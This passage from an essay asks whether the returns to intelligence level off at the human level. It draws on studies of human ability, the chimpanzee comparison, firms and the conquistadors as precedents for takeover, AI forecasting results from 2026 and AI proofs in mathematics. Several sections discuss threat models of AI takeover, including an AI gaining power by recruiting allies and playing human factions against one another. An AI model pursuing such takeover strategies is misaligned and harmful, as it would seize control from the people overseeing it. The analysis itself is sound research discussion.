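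So moving from the top one in a hundred to the top one in ten thousand seems to roughly double the chance of a rare academic success. The people Lubinski and Benbow single out from the extreme group and a similar group at Duke University include a holder of 43 patents, a lawyer who argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court and a deputy assistant to a president. Their careers are remarkable, but they aren't evidence that being at the top of the human range brings anything like control over other people. Few of them can have been seeking that kind of control, though, so we can't tell from their careers how many could have had it.

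The comparisons may also overstate the effect of ability. Universities and employers use tests and grades to decide whom to admit or hire, so a test score partly predicts the results of other tests. Lubinski and Benbow also report that enough special teaching makes high-scoring children more likely to have exceptional careers, and a high score at 12 is one way to get that teaching.

### Doctors, chief executives and politicians

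If we care about power, chief executives and politicians are a more direct source than patent holders. Barak and Edelman use Swedish army scores for this purpose, and set them beside annual earnings:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
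| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman cite this as support for their argument about long planning horizons.

But the same table shows scores rising with the size of the company. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), the source of the scores, shows a similar pattern in politics. It covers more than 200,000 people who stood for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat, and links them to records of the whole population. Scores are available only for men born between 1951 and 1980. Ability rises at each step from failed candidates to councillors, mayors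 and then members of parliament. Politicians also score higher than their own brothers, so growing up in a clever or well-connected family can't be the whole explanation.

People can argue that leaders don't need much intelligence by comparing occupations, or that they do by comparing ranks within one occupation. Dal Bó and colleagues were instead asking whether a democracy can attract able people without drawing them all from the elite.

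John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017) report a clearer downside in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* They tested the intelligence of 379 mid-level managers in multinational companies and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak years earlier, on the theory that people find it hard to follow someone whose reasoning is too far above their own.

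The study measured how managers come across, which matters for gaining power but isn't the same as getting results. The theory also puts the peak at a set distance above the followers' average IQ, so it moves when the followers change. A manager who could explain things at any level might not have a peak, and chatbots already adjust their explanations to the reader. The downward part of the curve also depends on a small number of people, because the sample had only 379 managers and few of them would have had an IQ above 130.

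### What the slopes leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of ability, even among people, because nobody assigns intelligence at random. The closest things to experiments, such as adding iodine to salt, mostly help children who have a deficiency, so they are evidence about the lower part of the range. In other data, people with more ability also tend to have had healthier childhoods, richer parents and longer schooling. Comparing brothers removes some of these differences, but brothers also differ in health, ambition and looks.

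The way people get into a group can hide the effect of ability within it. Suppose ability and success have a correlation r in the whole population, and let u be the standard deviation of ability inside the group divided by the standard deviation in the whole population. If ability alone decides who gets in, and the effect of ability is the same at every level, the correlation inside the group is

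$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

Among the ablest 1 per cent of people, the standard deviation of ability is about 0.31 times that of the whole population, so a correlation of 0.5 between ability and outcomes shrinks to 0.18. A given increase in ability still improves outcomes by the same amount, but people in this group differ much less in ability, so luck and temperament account for most of the remaining variation in their outcomes. Someone who has spent a career among physicists might therefore honestly report that intelligence makes little difference past a certain point.

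Comparisons between occupations have a related problem, since people choose their work. Swedish medical schools admit students largely on grades and test scores, while company boards look for experience, stamina and a talent for managing people. A doctor's high score therefore reflects the requirements for entering medicine and can't show how well the doctor would have run a truck manufacturer. For that we would need to know how similar companies fare under chief executives who score one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, which the Swedish averages don't show.

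Pay is also an awkward measure of achievement, because it is a market price. Barak and Edelman note that NASA employed people to do calculations by hand until the 1960s. A $10 calculator can now do that work, so the skill is worth almost nothing to an employer, even though people who have it are as able as ever. Pay can also rise without any change in ability. Böhm, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, uses Swedish records to show that pay in finance surged over several decades while workers' talent did not improve, either on average or at the top.

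In other cases, pay reflects only a small part of the value someone created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and the rest went to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. An agent seeking power might care about the full value of an invention or only about the part it could keep, depending on its plan. Wages measure neither very well, and they exclude anything an agent might take without consent.

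### Chimpanzees

To find an ability gap larger than any among people, we have to compare people with something else, such as chimpanzees. The two species shared an ancestor several million years ago. There are now about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what humans decide. If a modest difference in brains produced that result, an intelligence that exceeded ours by a comparable amount could gain a similar advantage over us.

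The size of the difference in brains also depends on the scale. Alexander uses the encephalisation quotient, which relates brain size to body size, and gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2).

How much we can learn from studies of people depends on how wide the human range of intelligence is. Yudkowsky has argued that an average person and Einstein are very close together on any objective scale of intelligence. If so, the Swedish and Finnish registers cover a tiny part of the curve. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, pointed out that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best, which suggests that the range is wide, at least in chess.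 Alexander considers the idea that the human range is as wide as the distance from an average person to a mouse, and finds it hard to believe but also hard to refute. If that idea is right, human data cover a fairly large share of the curve, and a system somewhat above Einstein would be a less radical departure from what we know.

A more basic objection is that individual intelligence may not be what separates us from chimpanzees. Barak and Edelman think the human talent for passing on knowledge matters more. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, and he need not have been cleverer. Barak and Edelman credit the scientific revolution with making the economy 10,000 times larger. That figure is high, since the usual estimates of growth since 1500 are a few hundredfold, but any such growth happened with the brains people already had. Our species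 is some 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands with stone tools.

Intelligence still matters in this explanation, because learning a culture requires it. Sotala cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that other animals don't reach human levels of thought even when people train them intensively. A moderate increase in ability may have taken our ancestors past a threshold, after which each generation could add to what the last one knew. If so, the return to crossing it was enormous, but it took a very long time to arrive and went to the species rather than to any individual.

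The main disagreement is over whether there is another threshold above human intelligence. Barak and Edelman doubt it, and compare human thought to a computer that can run any program. Such a computer can in principle compute whatever any other machine can, limited only by its memory and time. This argument seems weaker than it sounds, because machines that are equal in principle can still differ by any amount in practice. An old pocket computer with enough extra memory could run Stockfish, but it would run out of time in a game before it found a move.

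If culture explains our lead over chimpanzees, the comparison gives little support to the idea that AI systems could take over from people. Chimpanzees have almost no access to human knowledge, whereas people and AI systems draw on much the same recorded knowledge. AI systems might add to it much faster than people do, since copies of a program can share what one of them has learned. But they might also write down their findings in a form that people can use.

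### Firms and states

Large organisations are already more capable than any person. No individual could design and build an airliner, but Airbus does it routinely. Barak and Edelman even say that a group of people with internet access can beat any single person at practically any intellectual task. Sotala reports that Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people; quality superintelligence, which thinks much better; and collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A company is at best a weak version of the collective kind.

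In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move. Strong young players advised the voters, some of whom also used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves, in what he described as an exceptionally demanding game. The crowd played far better than its average member, but not better than the best individual. Adding people gives a group more labour and knowledge, and some protection against silly mistakes, but it doesn't obviously let the group think more deeply than its best thinker.

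A large company's success also owes much to its money, buildings and workforce, which the returns curve holds fixed. Corporations have outclassed individuals for centuries, but each one competes with others of about the same ability. The fact that none has taken over the world, which some people find reassuring, is therefore evidence about contests between rough equals.

Human members also limit an organisation. They leave, leak secrets, need sleep, take weeks to learn what a colleague knows, and may refuse an order to seize power. An organisation of AI copies might have few of these weaknesses. But a company's staff can vote, own property, sign contracts and walk into a government office, so the company starts with a good deal of power that a program on a server lacks.

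At least one company has ruled a large part of the world. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a London trading firm, controlled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. Most of its soldiers were Indians, and Indian bankers lent it much of the money. The company is a precedent for an agent gaining power by hiring people, but few would attribute its victories to its directors' superior intellect.

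### Cortés, Pizarro and the ones who failed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, collected faster examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and destroyed the Aztec Empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo argues that these forces had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and had better technology and cunning than their opponents, but not vastly better. If those advantages were enough, an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take over either.

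The Spaniards had advantages unrelated to cunning, including steel, horses and guns. Smallpox killed a great many people in the Aztec capital in 1520, including the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed Atahualpa's father and so set off the civil war that Atahualpa had only just won. It is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico, because tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés.

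Kokotajlo has answers to some of these objections. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515, against opponents who had guns and no special vulnerability to European diseases. Much of Cortés's skill was in recruiting allies. He learned which cities hated the Aztecs and offered them a war they already wanted. An AI that took over by playing one human faction against another would use the same skill.

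These cases weaken the claim that whoever starts with more resources must win. They are much poorer evidence about intelligence, because there is no reason to think the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs or the Incas. The Spaniards had weapons and experience of overseas conquest that their opponents lacked. To apply the example to AI, we have to assume that a large lead in intelligence would produce equally useful advantages for an AI that started without them, which is the point in dispute.

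We also remember successful expeditions better than failed ones. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with more men than Cortés had. Cortés defeated him and took over most of his army. Without this victory, which took luck and nerve, the conquest might well have collapsed later that year. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, with horses and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés, and four of the men survived.

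## AI forecasting as a test of a ceiling at human level

Forecasting world events is an open-world task at which AI has only just caught up with the best people, so it is a good place to look for a ceiling. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. As they see it, irreducible error leaves little room above good human forecasters. They admit that the prediction needs tightening, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events that get a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

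Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he could find no decisive refutation of this prediction. In July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he proposed treating it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then plateaus, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If AI goes far beyond the best people, we should worry that it will do the same at other skills. Alexander expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

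### How low a forecaster's error can go

A common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

$$(p-y)^2.$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the event's real probability is q, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

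The second term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. The first term remains, so even a perfect forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, on an event with a probability of 0.7.

That 0.21 looks like irreducible error, but it may only reflect how far someone has taken the analysis. Suppose 0.7 is the right figure for a certain kind of election if we go by the polls. A more thorough forecaster also reads local turnout records, and finds that these elections fall into two equal groups. The favourite wins 95 per cent of the time in one group and 45 per cent in the other. The average cost is now

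$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.55) = 0.1475,$$

or about 0.15. In general, splitting up the cases like this lowers the floor by the variance of the new probabilities, which here is 0.25², or 0.0625.

The forecaster who said 70 per cent was perfectly calibrated, because the favourites won 70 per cent of these elections. Good calibration therefore can't show that a forecaster has reached the floor. Whether the extra 0.0625 was irreducible depends on whether anyone could have read the turnout records. If so, a forecaster could have removed it by making better use of the available information, but if nobody had collected the records, removing it would have required new data.

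People have misjudged this floor before. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the specialists in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert predictions did barely better than chance. Ten years later, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described the superforecasters, who did much better, so the specialists' poor results had not shown that politics is mostly unpredictable.

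### The results of 2026

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a running comparison of AI and people. Metaculus projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so no bot could get onto the team by being lucky on the 99.

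The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of -20 means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. The bot team scored -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and -1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval -4.87 to 2.37) in spring 2026.

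Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the next season on 1 December:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | -8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | -20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in summer, but chance alone could produce a much larger lead (p = 0.935). Individually, they kept a clearer lead. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

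The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs another comparison called ForecastBench. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. Half the questions are about data series such as share prices, and AI had matched superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often need judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on these as well. The institute found no significant difference between Cassi and the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41). That doesn't prove there is no difference, and the institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

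Harford gives scores from October on an index where an infallible oracle gets 100 and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 50. Superforecasters had 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary human forecasters 62.8. Language models with no special tuning had just over 61. Ordinary people and ordinary models are both much closer to guesswork than to perfection, as Harford remarks, but the scores do not show how much room is left for improvement, even for the superforecasters. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event would get that score on average if each event had an 89 per cent chance of going one way. A mediocre forecaster could get the same score on questions that a better one would answer with near certainty.

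The most striking result came on 5 September, when AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In the spring cup, people took the top two places and a bot came third.

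More evidence is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. The Metaculus Cup that began in late August runs until 1 January 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a year-long contest that starts in early 2027 and is open to AI systems. Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question.

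### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the human baseline in ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism is specific. The human scores come from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems have also answered different, later questions, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

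FutureEval avoids most of this, because the professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and Metaculus combines their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. The spring results, which came out in September, made that argument out of date. However, the Metaculus professionals don't discuss the questions as a Good Judgment team would, so a team that works together might still be ahead of the bots.

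AI systems may also be copying market prices. Each ForecastBench market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the deadline. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without that price, and outside entrants don't publish what their systems saw. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that an entrant who submitted the price as its forecast would score 70.9 on the market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that, including many that presumably had access to the price.

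Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Someone who copied the market price on the day of the deadline would have scored 72.3, so neither result looks like pure copying. These are the only two entries that come close to beating the market convincingly, but neither lead would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries. The superforecasters certainly saw the market price, and one wrote that the market's 36 per cent seemed about right.

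Copying matters more for Alexander's test than for the claim of parity. The market price is a summary of what other forecasters think, so a system that mostly follows it can't get far ahead of them, however clever the system is. About half the market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100. If those prices are well calibrated, even an infallible forecaster could improve on them by less than 0.05 on average. Both facts would make AI scores cluster near the human level even if there were no ceiling there.

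Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did no better than the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters beat the market by being more confident. For instance, they held at 100 per cent before a rate cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the real chance was 95 per cent, the market's forecast would have been slightly better, with an expected squared error of 0.0484 at 92 per cent, compared with 0.0500 at 100 per cent.

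Luck is a serious problem for the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty questions. Alexander found that only two of the ten people who did best in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. A bot from the startup Preseen had fallen from third in spring to fortieth by then. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and says they can't prove AI is the equal of people. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. With so many bots entering, one could win by luck, though getting three into the top five would take more luck.

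Luck matters less in longer contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that the two best bots placed 9th and 11th out of 2,975 in a contest that ran through 2025, when the models were considerably weaker.

ForecastBench and FutureEval both put the best AI systems level with very good human forecasters. Neither result would be convincing alone. The ForecastBench comparison uses old human data but covers many questions, while FutureEval uses fresh human data but covers few. Because their weaknesses differ, the simplest explanation for their agreement is that the best AI systems are about level with these forecasters.

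### Whether the scores have flattened

Both sides of Alexander's test expected AI to reach parity with human forecasters along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not get meaningfully ahead, so parity does not yet contradict them. The results in the FutureEval table might even look like a plateau, since the bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals and then only one more.

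The data are too noisy to show a plateau. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have been improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would have gained roughly 3.6 points between the two seasons of 2026. The measured gain was one point, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so steady improvement fits the scores as well as a plateau does.

In spring, the difference between the teams varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a season of 99 questions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 4.5 points. Detecting a true lead of one point with the same probability would take about 2,000 questions. If AI becomes only slightly better than the professionals, it could be years before anyone can tell, and in the meantime people will argue over whether the lead is "meaningful". One possible yardstick is the difference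 between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters on ForecastBench, about six points on the index. A system that scored 75 there would be as far above superforecasters as they are above the public.

Another check doesn't require waiting. Two forecasters who have both reached the floor on the same information must agree, because there is only one best probability to give. If they disagree, their average does better than they typically do alone:

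$$\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(p_1-y)^2+(p_2-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}.$$

Two equally accurate forecasters who always differ by 20 percentage points could therefore cut their Brier scores by 0.01 by averaging their forecasts, which proves that neither was at the floor. The same reasoning applies to Metaculus's scores. The spread of the spring results implies that averaging the two teams' forecasts would have scored at most about half a point better than the mean of their two scores, so the bots and the professionals mostly agreed. We would expect this agreement if both were close to the floor, but also if they had read the same news and the bots had learned to forecast from people.

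De Neufville's account of how AI systems forecast gives some reason to expect more progress. The systems still fail to read some web pages that any person could read, are sometimes too sure of their reasoning and occasionally miss connections. Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix. If AI matches professionals despite faults that professionals don't have, fixing those faults should put it ahead, unless both are already so close to the lowest achievable error that the fixes would make no difference.

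Much of the AI's strength comes from doing more work. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and followed Vatican newsletters to see where the Pope was going. De Neufville once thought that AI would lack the judgement people get from living in the world, but now suspects that people use judgement partly because they don't have time for the full analysis. As with the turnout records in the example above, the information was available, but extracting it wasn't worth a week of anyone's time. An AI that outperformed people in this way would refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, although it would show the value of thoroughness more than of deeper insight.

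The prediction also concerns people with simple automated tools, and the best human forecasters now use AI for research. As their tools improve, it becomes harder to identify the human level where AI is supposed to level off. If a person with a full AI forecaster counts as a trained person with simple tools, AI can hardly ever outperform the human.

### Equal accuracy at a lower price

An AI system that is no more accurate than a superforecaster can still be much faster and cheaper. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

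This affects what a ceiling on accuracy would mean for power, but not whether there is one. An agent that steers by frequent small corrections needs many quick forecasts, and may gain more from thousands of good ones than from a single excellent one. Speed can also produce results that look like superior foresight. Some AI systems have made large profits on prediction markets, but they can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which no person has time to do.

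### Questions that tournaments leave out

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about what will happen within a few months. Anyone planning to change the world or take it over would also want to know what would happen if they did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten reported in November that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. The researchers thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected it to improve gradually, and they were working on a better measurement.

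A good conditional forecast can still be the wrong guide to action. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The Democrats win 80 per cent of the time if it is bad and 40 per cent if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 90 per cent of the time, and a good one turns bad 10 per cent of the time. The correct conditional forecast is a 63 per cent chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win and 30 per cent after a Republican one. But the winner has no effect on the economy in this example, so a causal forecast would give 50 per cent in both cases.

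AI could get closer to a causal forecast by considering many more combinations of circumstances than a person would have the patience for. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. But nobody can score a causal forecast about the real world, because we can't observe what would have happened under different circumstances.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested AI forecasting with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which computer-run nations found cities, trade, do research and fight. A researcher can load a saved game twice, change one thing in one copy and let both run on. The researchers gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them for forecasts about turns 90 to 270. They then turned one nation into a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and asked again. All nine models in the main comparison gained a little accuracy on average by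 taking the change into account. We can't say how people compare, because the ten people who tried a version of the task did no better than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability.

A larger study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven models on 475 games and found that models misjudge how much such a change matters. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. The study scored predictions of the effect's size on a scale where an exact prediction gets 1 and a prediction of no effect gets 0. In the standard version of the test, nine of the eleven models scored below -0.3, so they would have done better to assume that the change did nothing. They reacted as strongly to sham changes, chosen because they should hardly matter, as to real ones.

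Freeciv also lets researchers estimate the floor itself, by running the same game forward many times with different luck. Li and colleagues estimated how well a forecaster could do if it knew everything about the game except future dice rolls. Across all their tasks, the best model got 29 per cent of the way from a simple baseline to that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eleven models, got 51 per cent of the way when it had the same reports on each game as before, plus analytical tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Better knowledge and analysis therefore closed nearly a third of the gap between the best model and the limit.

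We can't infer from Freeciv where the floor lies in politics, because Freeciv is a closed game whose nations follow fixed programs, and nobody can rerun a real election with different luck. Models that do well in Freeciv also tend to forecast real-world events well, though Lee and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.43.

Long-range questions may be where AI does worst. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values rather than a yes or no. More capable models tended to make better forecasts of values in the game Freeciv 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy), but worse ones 210 turns ahead (-0.42). The researchers found the same reversal in records of 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine, where the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks ahead to -0.41 at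 twenty.

The cause seems to be growth that speeds up and then breaks. More capable models are better at spotting such growth and raise their highest estimates to follow it, so they miss by more when it stops. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its central estimate was still about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for Covid cases but not for hyperinflation. These models were older than the systems that reached parity and could not do research, so the newest ones may do better. But yes-or-no scoring hides this kind of mistake. The more capable models did better, as usual, on matching yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games.

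Tournaments can't easily test forecasts over decades, since nobody wants to wait that long for a result. A forecaster at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that the limit on prediction in politics must be low because governments react to one another, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. Reactions do make prediction harder, but a strong chess player often foresees an opponent's reply. An agent with some power can also influence the outcome it is predicting, which a bystander can't do. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, points out that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them go there.

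### Forecasts about AI itself

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Early in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. When Alexander wrote in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and one did.

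Some researchers at the institute see nothing wrong with this. An event with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, and progress in different parts of AI moves together, so a single misjudgement can look like a long run of failures. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, which works badly for an event that has never happened and is becoming more likely every month. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help either, because, according to the researchers, it raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow.

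These errors are some evidence that superforecasters are not at the floor on every subject. Alexander notes that people who simply extended the lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. They used public information, but someone always turns out to be right, so this evidence would be stronger if somebody had picked them out in advance. But AI forecasters underestimated AI along with the human forecasters, which suggests that they had learned human forecasting habits, including one that fails here.

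## AI in mathematics and in experimental science

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters perform too similarly for anyone to say which are ahead, but AI has a clear lead in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These are the first observed cases of AI outperforming the best people on questions that nobody knew the answer to.

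One of the problems concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", its speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that blows up. A fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches out, turning ever faster while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

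In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. This 1859 conjecture describes where a certain function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

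Four days later OpenAI released two more results. One determines how fast any method can multiply large grids of numbers. The other is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as a budget and a list of minimum requirements. Strongly polynomial means that the number of arithmetic steps stays manageable however many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. These were the famous cases among a great many. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* counts 372 major problems in a single OpenAI release that autumn.

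### How the matrix result works

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for graphics, for simulations and for AI itself. If both grids have n rows and n columns, the textbook method finds each of the n² numbers in the answer by adding up n products, so it takes about n³ steps. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen discovered how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix divides into four blocks, and the same trick works on the blocks, then on the blocks inside them, and so on down. If M(n) is the number of multiplications, then

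$$M(n) = 7\,M(n/2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(n) = n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}.$$

The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. Over several decades, researchers lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

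In October OpenAI published a method, found by one of its models, for multiplying matrices with an exponent as close to 2.25 as desired. At an exponent of 2.25, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 5.6 million steps, compared with 13 million at 2.37 and a billion by the textbook method. These counts ignore constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

The November proof rules out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts from a seemingly unrelated problem, checking a list for repeated entries. One way to do this is to sort the list with a fixed network of comparisons and then compare neighbours. The model's proof shows that if someone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 2.25, the same algebra would compress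 the networks for many separate lists into one much smaller network. That network would do less than the minimum work needed to check the lists for repeats, so the faster method can't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

The minimum for checking lists turned out to be news as well. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT came across it while reading the paper. For a list of n items, a circuit of ordinary logic gates needs at least about

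$$n(\log n)^a$$
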